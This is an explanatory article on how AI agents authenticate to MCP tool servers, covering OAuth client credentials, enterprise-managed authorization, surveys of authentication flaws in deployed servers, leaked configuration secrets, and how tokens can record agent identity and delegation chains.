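OAuth has a method for unattended programs called *client credentials*. The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mentioned it for cases where the client is "another application (not a human)", such as an agent that checks the stock at a particular store. Later revisions dropped it. McAdams (2025), in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, pointed out that the specification no longer covered what to do when no user was available, and proposed restoring the method, which then returned as an optional extension.

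An administrator first registers the nightly job with the wiki's authorization server, which gives it a client ID. The job can then prove its identity either by sending a *client secret*, which works like a password, or by signing a statement with a private key whose matching public key the authorization server has on file. McAdams recommends the signed statement, but expected developers who needed something quickly to use secrets because more systems support them.

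The statement is a *JSON Web Token* (JWT), a set of claims with a digital signature. According to Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials*, it typically contains these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "nightly-wiki-check",
  "sub": "nightly-wiki-check",
  "aud": "https://auth.example.com",
  "iat": 1791342000,
  "exp": 1791342300
}
```

The job is both the issuer (`iss`) and the subject (`sub`) because it makes the statement about itself. The audience (`aud`) may contain only the authorization server's own identifier, so a different authorization server should reject the statement. The last two values are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since 1970. The job issued this statement at 03:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, and it expires five minutes later.

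The job signs the claims and sends them to the token endpoint, which it can find through the same metadata documents as in the consent flow:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=client_credentials
&scope=pages%3Aread%20pages%3Awrite
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com%2Fmcp
&client_assertion_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Aclient-assertion-type%3Ajwt-bearer
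&client_assertion=SIGNED_STATEMENT
```

The authorization server checks the signature against the job's public key, checks the audience and the expiry time, and replies:

```json
{
  "access_token": "ACCESS_TOKEN",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "pages:read pages:write"
}
```

The job then calls the tool server like any other client. When the token expires, the job signs a new statement and requests another token, so it doesn't need a refresh token.

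A job with a client secret leaves out the two `client_assertion` parameters and sends its ID and secret in a `Basic` header. Atlassian's personal tokens use the same kind of header, but the job sends this one to the authorization server, so the tool server never receives the secret. If the tool server's logs leak, an attacker gets an access token that may already have expired.

The job still has to store a secret. Model Context Protocol warns that an attacker with a leaked client secret can silently authenticate as the application until someone rotates the secret. The signed statement reduces the risk because the private key never leaves the job's machine, although an intruder on that machine could steal the key. *Machine-to-machine (M2M) MCP authentication with the client credentials grant*, a guide from the MCP gateway vendor Zuplo, mentions a way to avoid storing any secret. If the agent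 and the tool server run in the same cloud, the cloud platform can recognise the agent's program and issue it a token directly.

As of July 2026, the extension had little support in finished applications. McAdams's proposal has the status "Final", but Zuplo found the extension's text still in a directory for drafts at the end of the month. Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, which volunteers maintain, listed no client that supported the extension. Anthropic, which makes Claude, states that Claude does not support access tokens issued without a user. The official software kits for TypeScript, Python and Go do include the method, so it is mainly useful to developers who write their own agents.

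Those developers can also skip the extension and have the agent's code request an access token from the authorization server and put it in the request header. The tool server receives the same kind of request either way.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes a newer three-stage system for extensions: Experimental, Beta and Stable. To become Stable, an extension needs two independent implementations that work together, one client and one server.

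### When the company approves the connection

The other OAuth method is for employees who are present but whose company wants to decide which tool servers their agents may use. It relies on the company's *identity provider*, the service through which employees sign in to their work applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) explains that in an ordinary consent flow, an employee can connect one application to another without the connection being visible to the identity provider. The company may therefore not know that an agent has access to the wiki.

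With *enterprise-managed authorization*, the client must first send a request to the identity provider. The agent's application and the wiki's authorization server must already use the same identity provider for sign-in, and an administrator must have set a policy for the connection.

The employee starts by signing in to the agent's application through the identity provider. The application receives an *ID token*, a signed statement that this employee has signed in to this application. It cannot use the ID token at the wiki, because an ID token is only for the application it names. It therefore asks the identity provider to exchange it. The parameters are left unencoded here to make them easier to read:

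```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: idp.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

subject_token=ID_TOKEN
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&audience=https://auth.example.com
&requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
&resource=https://mcp.example.com/mcp
&scope=pages:read pages:write
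&client_assertion=SIGNED_STATEMENT
&client_assertion_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-bearer
```

The identity provider checks that the ID token names the client that is making the request. It then applies the administrator's policy, which might depend on the employee's role or group. If the policy forbids the connection, the client gets an error. Otherwise, the identity provider returns an *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, or ID-JAG:

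```json
{
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag",
  "access_token": "ID_JAG",
  "token_type": "N_A",
  "expires_in": 300
}
```

The field name `access_token` is misleading. The standard for token exchange requires a field of that name, but the ID-JAG cannot open the wiki. It is a signed message from the identity provider to the wiki's authorization server, with contents such as:

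```json
{
  "jti": "9e43f81b64a3",
  "iss": "https://idp.example.com",
  "sub": "U019488227",
  "email": "ana@example.com",
  "aud": "https://auth.example.com",
  "client_id": "writing-agent",
  "resource": "https://mcp.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "pages:read pages:write",
  "iat": 1791378000,
  "exp": 1791378300
}
```

The `sub` value identifies the employee, and `client_id` identifies the agent's application as the wiki's authorization server knows it. The identity provider may have granted fewer scopes than the client requested. The client now takes the ID-JAG to the wiki's authorization server and authenticates with its own credentials there:

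```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Authorization: Basic CLIENT_ID_AND_SECRET
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

assertion=ID_JAG
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
```

The authorization server verifies that a trusted identity provider signed the ID-JAG, that its type, audience and expiry time are correct, and that its `client_id` matches the client making the request. Because of this last check, someone who steals the ID-JAG can't use it without the client's credentials.

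The authorization server then has to find the employee's account. Atlassian says this is harder than it sounds, because the identifier could be an opaque string, an email address or something else, depending on the identity provider. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* recommends using `sub` as the main identifier and matching by email only for accounts that existed before the company adopted the system.

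If the authorization server finds the account and its own rules allow the access, it issues an ordinary access token. It can still reduce the scopes or refuse. The client sends the access token to the tool server, and the employee never sees a consent screen for the wiki.

The authorization server should not issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the client can present the ID-JAG again if it is still valid, or ask the identity provider for a new one. Some identity providers accept their own refresh tokens for this, so the employee doesn't have to sign in again. The identity provider can apply the current policy each time the client asks for a new ID-JAG.

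This gives a company one place to withdraw access when an employee leaves. Model Context Protocol describes the effect as immediate across all clients, but, as in the consent flow, an access token the client already holds may work until it expires. In an example from Parecki and colleagues, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours.

Supporters also argue that fewer prompts make people safer. The Agentic AI Foundation warns of "consent fatigue", in which users who see too many requests approve them without reading. This is a reasonable argument, but removing the prompt also removes the employee's chance to refuse. Atlassian says that its tools can already be connected when the employee signs in to Claude, so an employee who never intended to give an agent access to the wiki may not realise that the agent has it. Access then depends on the administrator's policy, and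 a mistake in that policy affects every employee it covers.

InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reported in July that MCP's maintainers had promoted the extension to stable status. The standard it depends on, ID-JAG, was still an IETF draft in its version of 21 May 2026, and Atlassian described its own support as a private beta.

The identity provider, the client and the authorization server must also all support the method. The July support matrix listed one supporting client, Archestra.AI, but it was probably incomplete, since the Agentic AI Foundation names Claude as another. The OpenID Foundation (2026) planned to include the extension in an event to test whether products from different companies work together.

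### OAuth or token, and person present or absent

An agent can use OAuth or an API token whether or not a user is present. Atlassian's guidance pairs OAuth with interactive use and API tokens with unattended jobs, which is sensible for its server. But with client credentials, an unattended job can use OAuth without a user taking part at any point. API keys can also be used interactively. In an Anthropic beta feature, an organisation's owner enters one API key for a tool server, and Claude sends that key for every member. The server receives only the shared key, even when an employee is at the keyboard reading each answer.

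| Route | OAuth? | Who allows the access | Must a user be present to connect? | What the client keeps | What the tool server receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent flow | Yes | The user | Yes, the first time | Often a refresh token | An access token |
| Personal API token | No | The user who creates it, if an administrator has enabled tokens | No | The API token | The same API token |
| Service account key | No | An administrator | No | The key | The same key |
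| Client credentials | Yes | An administrator | No | A client secret or private key | An access token |
| Enterprise-managed authorization | Yes | An administrator, through the identity provider | Yes, to sign in to the client | An ID token and sometimes a refresh token | An access token |

An administrator who disables API tokens to keep a person involved removes one kind of long-lived secret, but does not ensure that anyone is present when the agent edits a page. The nightly job could still connect with client credentials, if the authorization server supports them, or with a refresh token from an approval that an employee gave months earlier.

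## How do deployed servers authenticate, and where do they fail?

MCP makes authorisation optional, so only a survey of real servers can show how many require a credential and what kind. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed survey of live servers so far.

### A scan of the public internet

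The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, for text typical of MCP, such as `tools/list`. After they filtered out ordinary web pages, 28,715 candidates remained, each with a distinct IP address and port combination. A script then sent each candidate the message that opened a session in earlier versions of MCP, and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

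| What the server asks for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Among servers that asked for a credential, OAuth and static tokens were therefore about equally common.

Anyone who found one of the 3,233 open servers could call its tools. This is not always a mistake, since a server that only offers public documentation has little to protect. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. They left the rest of the open servers for later work, so nobody knows how many others expose similar data.

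The total also counts some deployments more than once. When the researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates, such as several copies of one service.

### Testing 119 consent flows

The researchers had to register a client with a server before they could test its consent flow. Doing this by hand at thousands of servers would have taken too long, so they kept only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised an endpoint for dynamic registration, where a client can register itself.

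Besides the duplicates, they removed 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication and 7 that returned a response before any user had done anything. They could not test another 573. Company access controls blocked testing on 316, connections or other steps failed on 207, and 50 didn't support dynamic registration after all. This left 119 servers, about 5% of those that used OAuth.

The researchers connected to each server from Visual Studio Code and recorded the traffic. Their software looked for nine kinds of flaw, some visible in the recording and others only in the server's response to an altered request. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone's account. They checked all 379 alerts by hand and rejected 54 as false.

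All 119 servers had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues give a total of 325, although their counts for the nine kinds add up to 335. They group the flaws into four categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | The server lets an anonymous client register any redirect address, or accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 115 (96.6%) |
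| Open client environments | The server doesn't insist on PKCE, or its consent page doesn't show where the authorization code will go | 102 (85.7%) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The server checks redirect addresses loosely, accepts a code twice, or the flow uses a missing or predictable `state` value | 34 (28.6%) |
| Delegated authorization | A protection is lost between the tool server and another service behind it | 18 (15.1%) |

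In the first category, 114 servers accepted any redirect address. This is close to what dynamic registration was designed to do, which is to let servers accept previously unknown clients. An attacker who registers a client still needs either a user to approve it or a server that skips approval. But 72 of the 119 servers did not show the redirect address on the consent page, so even a careful user could not have seen where the authorization code was going. The flaws often occurred together, and 39 servers had problems in at least three categories.

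At 81 servers, a client could omit the PKCE challenge or use the weak `plain` method. An honest client that sends a hashed challenge may still be protected at such a server, but an attacker can prepare a request without one, and the server will accept it.

The researchers reported the confirmed flaws that had practical consequences and received nine CVE identifiers (public catalogue numbers for software vulnerabilities), seven of them concerning open registration.

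The 96.6% rate of registration flaws can't be generalized to all OAuth servers, because the researchers chose servers that offered dynamic registration. The 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise it may not offer it at all. The 316 servers behind company access controls may also be better protected than those the researchers could access.

It is also not unusual for a test to find some flaw in nearly every OAuth system. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 general OAuth providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could weaken PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% in the MCP sample. MCP servers may do worse, but the two studies chose their servers differently.

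The registration problems probably arose partly because operators had little experience with dynamic registration. According to the software engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), almost nobody had implemented it before MCP.

Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a vendor's blog post, contrasts the survey with the July 2026 deprecation of dynamic registration and claims that deployed servers did not follow the specification. The survey cannot support that claim, because it came out about two months before the new revision of the specification.

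### Consent bypass at Square

Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes flaws that let an attacker take over an account if the user clicked one malicious link. The company found them in the MCP servers of several well-known organisations, reported them in July and August 2025, and says the vendors fixed them in late September.

The flaws came from how these organisations added MCP to their existing sign-in systems. Only 27 of the 660 authorization servers Obsidian tested supported dynamic registration. An organisation without it could put its MCP server in front of its main authorization server as a proxy with one shared client ID, so a user's earlier approval could carry over to an attacker's client.

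At one organisation, which Obsidian does not name, neither the proxy nor the main server requested consent. The access token also contained a key to the organisation's underlying API, so anyone who stole the token could call the API directly and bypass the tool server's restrictions.

Square, a payments company, had a consent screen at the proxy, but its server didn't check that the person who approved the agent there was the same person who completed the sign-in. An attacker could approve a malicious agent and then have the victim complete the sign-in with a click. Anyone who had previously authorised Square's MCP server was vulnerable, because Square's main server recognised the shared client ID from that approval and showed no prompt. In a demonstration, Obsidian Security obtained a token this way and used it to call Square's API as the victim. Such a token could give access to transaction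 history and bank account details.

Someone else had already reported the problem to Square, which then restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register. Clients registered before the fix kept working, so an attacker with an old registration could still use the bypass. Obsidian recommends tying the whole flow to the browser session in which the user gave consent.

Obsidian also used the website builder Wix to show how an attacker could defeat even that check by planting a cookie from another Wix subdomain. Obsidian assumed that the attacker controlled the subdomain, and it simulated this setup on its own computer, so it did not show that Wix customers were exposed.

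MCP's maintainers added guidance on these problems to the specification's security advice in November 2025. Obsidian expects Client ID Metadata Documents to remove one of the main reasons for building such proxies, but when it published its post, only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers it had tested supported these documents.

Clients can have authorisation flaws too. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports weaknesses in several MCP clients, including Visual Studio Code and Gemini CLI, that could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. A scan that only examines servers would miss these weaknesses.

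### Why other studies give different figures

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, August 2026) reported that 91.8% of the servers in a security audit lacked OAuth. The corresponding figure from the May survey is about 70%, counting both open servers and those with static tokens.

Padilla searched eleven sources, including certificate logs, software registries, MCP directories and the two search engines from the May survey. Four runs in July 2026 produced 640 confirmed servers. Padilla audited 414 of them and found no OAuth on 380.

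Most of the difference probably comes from how the audit selected servers. For ethical reasons, Padilla tested only servers that anyone could reach without authentication. A server that follows MCP's consent flow refuses the first request that lacks a token, so this rule would normally have excluded it. The 91.8% therefore describes a group that left out many OAuth servers.

Padilla's "no OAuth" figure also includes servers that use static tokens or API keys, so it isn't a count of servers without credentials. Anyone could call the tools on 106 of 464 servers (23%) in the one run where Padilla counted this. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that every audited server was open, unless some servers accept a first message from anyone but require a credential to use a tool.

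The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers confirmed in that run, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla suggests that many are test deployments or temporary copies that developers automatically start and stop.

The audit led to 68 vulnerability reports, including one about a document search tool that passed a user's text straight into a database query. OAuth would limit who could reach such a tool, but an authenticated user could still exploit it.

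*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), an earlier study from the security company Astrix, reported that only 8.5% of servers use OAuth. Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model read their introductory documentation (README files). By this analysis, 88% of the servers needed credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal tokens. The model could not identify the credential type in another 26.4%.

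Skverer did not contact any running servers or read their source code. The study also covers fewer servers than its title suggests, since about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server. In the same post, Astrix released a tool for managing static secrets, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

The README study and the May survey often count different credentials. Suppose a developer publishes a local tool server for Confluence that reads an API token from its environment. Skverer would correctly count it under static credentials because it uses that token to reach Confluence, even though the client needs no credential to reach the server. If someone then put the server on the internet without requiring clients to authenticate, Zhou and colleagues would also be correct to count it as having no authentication.

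The 8.5% figure has since been cited without this context. API Evangelist's *Week of June 21* (2026) attributed to Microsoft the claim that 8.5% of "deployed" MCP servers use OAuth, and concluded that the other 91.5% had no solid authorisation. The number matches Astrix's, which was based on documentation and did not account for how many copies of each program were running.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reached a different result by scanning the source code of 14,353 servers from MCP's official registry, using a snapshot from August 2026. The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for signs of unauthenticated exposure, such as a setting that disables authentication or accepts connections from any network. Kraishan then checked 42 of these findings by hand, judged 30 to be genuine, and reduced the estimate to 6.83%. Source code alone cannot show whether a deployed server is exposed,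 because an operator may put a gateway in front of a server that has no authentication check of its own.

The choice of directory can reverse the finding on whether most servers require authentication. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reached 76 servers from two directories and found that 63 of them, or 83%, required authentication. Of these, 53 ran on Smithery, a commercial platform whose gateway requires a token for every server it hosts. Among the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required authentication and 7 were open. The sample is small, and its stated date of June 2025 is doubtful because Kraishan found no records in the official registry from before September 2025.

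| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers found through search engines | Servers that ask the client for no credential | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, chosen because they were open to testing | Servers without OAuth, including those with static tokens | 91.8% |
| Skverer | README files from 5,205 repositories | Servers that use OAuth, often to reach another service | 8.5% |
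| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 registered servers | Code with signs of unauthenticated exposure | 9.57%, or 6.83% after correction |
| Sohail | 76 live servers from two directories | Servers that require authentication | 83% |

Other scans add little certainty. Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 servers through Shodan and checked 119 by hand, and all 119 showed their tools to anyone. (The match with the 119 servers in the OAuth tests is a coincidence.) In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security company Bitsight had found about 1,000 exposed servers without authorisation. Bloomberry, in an analysis of servers published by companies, last updated in March 2026, found no authentication at 38.7% of those whose method it could determine. The samples are too different to show that the share of open servers fell from 100% to about 40%.

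### Secrets in configuration files

An API token can also leak when a developer saves it in an agent's configuration file and publishes the file with the rest of a project. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials, searched public GitHub repositories for *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) and found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files. According to GitGuardian's post about the report (2026), 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, were valid.

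Of the valid secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. Keys for web search and similar services were also common. Most of these probably give a tool server access to another service, so they are the kind of credential the README study counted. A stolen search key may only run up a bill, but a connection string can give a thief access to a whole database.

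GitGuardian partly blames the documentation, because popular setup guides tell users to put keys directly into configuration files or command lines. Kraishan found much less insecure handling of secrets in the servers' own source code. The scanner flagged it in 0.69% of servers, and only 16 of the 42 findings checked by hand were genuine. Users can leak their keys even when a server's code is clean, so a code review would not reveal most of this problem.

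The 24,008 secrets also don't give a leak rate, because nobody knows how many MCP configuration files exist. Most are probably on private computers. Nobody knows how many of the leaked keys thieves have used, either.

### Servers that outsiders cannot see

The largest gap in these studies is private company servers. A server on an internal network does not appear in Shodan, and its code is unlikely to be on public GitHub. These servers may hold the most valuable data, such as payroll records or details of unreleased products. The May survey found the customer database only because its owner had exposed it by mistake.

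The public data don't show whether private servers are better or worse protected than public ones. They could be better protected, since companies often have security staff and an existing sign-in service, or worse, if their operators rely on the internal network to keep strangers out and don't check who is calling.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) illustrates how authentication can vary within a company. In its examples, a data warehouse uses OAuth, an automation system accepts only a static API key, and a monitoring server may need no authentication. The same tool server may have to act for an employee in one call and for a scheduled job in the next. The paper describes a design problem and does not report how common each arrangement is.

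Internet scans also miss local servers, which Padilla suggests may be the majority of all MCP servers. The main risks for local servers are the secrets they store and the other programs on the same computer.

### Flawed OAuth and static tokens

The evidence shows that using OAuth does not in itself make a server safe. At Square, after users had approved a legitimate connection on a real consent screen, an attacker could still get a token with one more click. A consent flow adds registration endpoints and redirects, which an attacker can try to exploit from anywhere. A static token avoids these weaknesses, but an attacker who finds a copy in a public file can use it immediately.

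It is much harder to say which method does more harm. Zhou and colleagues looked for detailed flaws only in OAuth servers, so there is no failure rate for static tokens to compare with the 119 out of 119 for OAuth. Such a rate would be difficult to measure from outside, because although a researcher can start an OAuth flow and watch how the server responds, they cannot tell from a server's refusal whether its static tokens expire or how many people have copies.

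The available counts also measure different things, since the OAuth tests count weaknesses in servers and GitGuardian counts leaked secrets. A server with a weak consent flow might have ten users or a million, and an attacker may have to trick each of them separately. One leaked database password might expose every customer at once, or open an empty test database. To rank the two methods, researchers would need to know how many people and programs use each kind of credential. They would also need records of actual thefts that show which kind the attacker used, how the attacker got it and what it opened.

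## Whose identity does the tool server see?

At the end of a consent flow, the authorization server knows which user approved which client. Someone who investigates a bad edit later may need to know more than that. Call the employee Ana. Four identities may lie behind the call that changes her page:

- The *user* is Ana, who asked for the correction.
- The *client application* is the product she typed the request into, Writing Agent in the earlier examples.
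- The *running instance* is one execution of that product, started for one job. Ana's colleagues may have dozens of others running at the same moment.
- An *upstream agent* is one that passed the work on. Ana might have asked a planning agent to prepare for the maintenance window, and the planning agent might have handed the page correction to Writing Agent.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides the software more finely, into the trained model, the agent (a model configured with instructions and tools) and the workload (the running process). One agent can run as thousands of workloads at once. An investigator might need to tell the three apart, because a bad edit could come from a change to the model, a badly written instruction or a compromised machine.

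### What each credential reveals

The table shows the most information about the four identities that the wiki's tool server could get from the credential alone. The entries are examples with invented names, and a real server may log less.

| Credential | User | Client application | Running instance | Upstream agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal API token | `ana@example.com` | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
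| Service account key | Unknown | `wiki-jobs`, if only one program uses the account | Unknown | Unknown |
| OAuth access token from a consent flow | `ana@example.com` | Writing Agent's client ID | Unknown | Unknown |
| Token that names user and agent | `ana@example.com` | Writing Agent's client ID | `writing-agent-run-52` | `planning-agent-run-9`, if the token includes it |

The tool server can't identify an agent from a personal token, because every program that uses Ana's token looks like Ana. The name that an MCP client sends with its requests doesn't prove its identity either, since the client chooses the name. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that sharing credentials with agents this way leaves an accountability gap. The gap matters most for transactions that nobody should be able to disown later, such as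 those involving payments or health records. If Ana denies having changed the page, a log that contains only her name can't show which program did it.

When an agent connects with a service account key, the server cannot identify Ana as the user. If forty employees use the agent with that one key, all their requests reach the server under the same account. Atlassian then applies the service account's permissions, so an employee who has no right to edit a page might get the agent to edit it, unless the agent's own software checks first. This problem doesn't arise for a nightly job that no employee requested.

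An OAuth access token can identify both Ana and the client, but the client ID identifies a registration, not necessarily a running instance. If the ID is the address of a metadata document, every copy of Writing Agent shares it. Dynamic registration may give each installation its own ID, but a client can register under any name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation with its AI identity community group, concludes that neither kind of ID is enough to identify an agent. If one run goes wrong, the wiki's operator can block Ana's connection or the whole product, but can't use the client ID to block only that run.

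Identity is even harder to represent when several people share an agent. Suppose a team adds an agent to a chat channel, where one member asks it to edit a page, another changes the wording and a third has no access to the page. A token that names only one user would misrepresent who made the request. South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions.

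### What Atlassian's audit log records

Every tool call through Atlassian's server creates an entry in the customer's audit log, on all subscription tiers. Atlassian says each entry includes the tool name, the action and the user who performed it. If Ana connected through OAuth, the log should list her as the user who called `updateConfluenceContent`. These entries have their own filter, so an administrator can also tell that Ana's change came through the tool server.

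Atlassian's list of fields does not include the client application or the running instance. If Ana has connected two agents, the administrator may not be able to tell which one made the edit.

Atlassian warns that calls made with API tokens may run under a service account and that the log may have no separate entries for the people using the agent. It advises customers to give that account as few permissions as possible and to review its activity regularly.

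The records of who has connected an agent are less complete. For customers who pay for Guard Standard, a security product, Atlassian logs the first time a user authorises the MCP app through OAuth, but not later authorisations by other users. Atlassian's feature request *Enhance Audit Logs* asks for log entries so that administrators can track these connections. It says the log records no OAuth connections, which conflicts with the documentation, though the two may describe different dates or subscriptions.

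The September 2025 version of Atlassian's *Monitor MCP server activity* also described a log, for customers on higher tiers, of every API endpoint that the MCP app called. The current version doesn't mention this log, so an administrator who relied on it would need to check whether Atlassian still provides it.

### Impersonation and delegation

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation by whether a server can tell the agent from Ana, not by how much the token permits. A token that names only Ana is an impersonation token even if it allows just one edit within the next minute. A delegation token normally names the agent as well.

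The standard also sets out the steps of a token exchange. Suppose Ana's company has an identity provider that issues a short-lived token about her and another about the running instance. Decoded, the token about Ana contains:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://idp.example.com",
  "aud": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "pages:read pages:write",
  "exp": 1791378300,
  "may_act": { "sub": "writing-agent-run-52" }
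}
```

The optional `may_act` claim states who may act for her. The token about the instance is shorter:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://idp.example.com",
  "aud": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "writing-agent-run-52",
  "exp": 1791378300
}
```

Writing Agent sends both to the wiki's authorization server, Ana's as the *subject token* and its own as the *actor token*. The parameters are again unencoded for readability:

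```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Authorization: Basic CLIENT_ID_AND_SECRET
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

resource=https://mcp.example.com/mcp
&scope=pages:read pages:write
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=TOKEN_ABOUT_ANA
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&actor_token=TOKEN_ABOUT_RUN_52
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
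```

The authorization server validates both tokens and can compare `may_act` with the actor token's `sub`. It should also authenticate the client, because otherwise a thief with one stolen token could trade it for others. If its policy allows the delegation, it issues a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com/mcp",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
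  "client_id": "writing-agent",
  "scope": "pages:read pages:write",
  "exp": 1791381600,
  "act": { "sub": "writing-agent-run-52" }
}
```

The top-level `sub` is still Ana, and the `act` (actor) claim identifies the running instance. If Writing Agent had sent only Ana's token, the authorization server could have issued the same token without `act`. The tool server would then have seen only Ana, which is impersonation. Even when a client sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties.

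The `client_id` and the actor are easy to confuse. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes always using `client_id` for the registered client, `sub` for the person or organisation that authorised the access, and `act.sub` for whoever is using that access. It would also let a token include the actor's entity type. The proposal is an individual draft, not yet a standard, and existing systems represent actors differently.

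The exchange does not tie the new token to the old ones. In this example, the tokens about Ana and the instance expire at 13:05 UTC, but the new token works until 14:00. If the company revokes Ana's original token at 13:03, the new one may still work, because the standard does not require systems to pass on the revocation.

The new token may also still be a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has a copy. If an intruder used one, the log would attribute the intruder's actions to run 52. NIST recommends adding Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the client signs each request with a private key and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. A copied token is then useless without the private key.

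### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the planning agent delegated the correction to Writing Agent, and the tool server must call a separate wiki API to carry it out. The tool server can exchange the token it received for one that the API accepts. The result might contain:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://wiki-api.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://mcp.example.com",
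    "act": {
      "sub": "writing-agent-run-52",
      "act": { "sub": "planning-agent-run-9" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, now the tool server, and each inner one identifies an earlier actor. Under the standard, the API may base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and the inner claims are for information. If the company has forbidden Writing Agent to edit this page, the API cannot enforce the ban by reading the second-level `act`. The tool server or the authorization server has to enforce it while the agent is still the current actor.

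The chain is also only as trustworthy as the servers that wrote it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain across several exchanges, so one server might keep every actor while another drops all but the last. Their draft proposes six profiles, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part of it.

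One reason to disclose less is that a full chain could reveal to an outside service which agents a company uses and how it divides its work. South describes a wider conflict between accountability and privacy, because an identifier that lets an auditor follow an agent across services also lets others follow it.

South also considers tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow by itself, such as those in the Macaroons and Biscuits formats. The planning agent could make a copy that permits only page edits and give it to Writing Agent without contacting an authorization server. This saves time, but if Ana later withdraws the planning agent's access, no mechanism immediately revokes the copies.

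### Should agents have identities of their own?

None of the sources here defends letting agents pass as users. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. A company could then limit or remove one agent without changing Ana's account. South describes a draft extension to SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting staff accounts, that would let a company manage agents the same way. Vendors including Microsoft and Okta have developed identity products for agents, but these work together only to a limited extent.

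Researchers disagree about how much of this needs new technology. Otsuka and colleagues take the most radical position, that identity infrastructure for agents "must be designed from first principles". They argue that an agent can behave differently when given the same input twice, that anyone with a copy of a model can run many identical instances, and that agents often keep no memory between tasks. An agent also has nothing comparable to a fingerprint, which stays with a person for life.

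NIST would build on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. SPIFFE gives each running program a short-lived cryptographic identity after checking the program and the machine it runs on. South expects companies to extend service accounts in this way in the near term, adding details such as the agent's model, provider and version. South also thinks existing OAuth methods work well when one company controls both the agent and its tools and a user is waiting for the result. If every vendor had a separate identity system, one agent could have dozens of identities.

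Existing methods can address some of Otsuka and colleagues' objections. Companies already run many identical copies of ordinary programs, and SPIFFE can tell the copies apart. Unpredictable behaviour is a better argument against trusting an identified agent than against identifying it with existing tools, since a verified employee can also act unexpectedly. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE as ready for production, but note that it shows which process is running, not what the process will do next.

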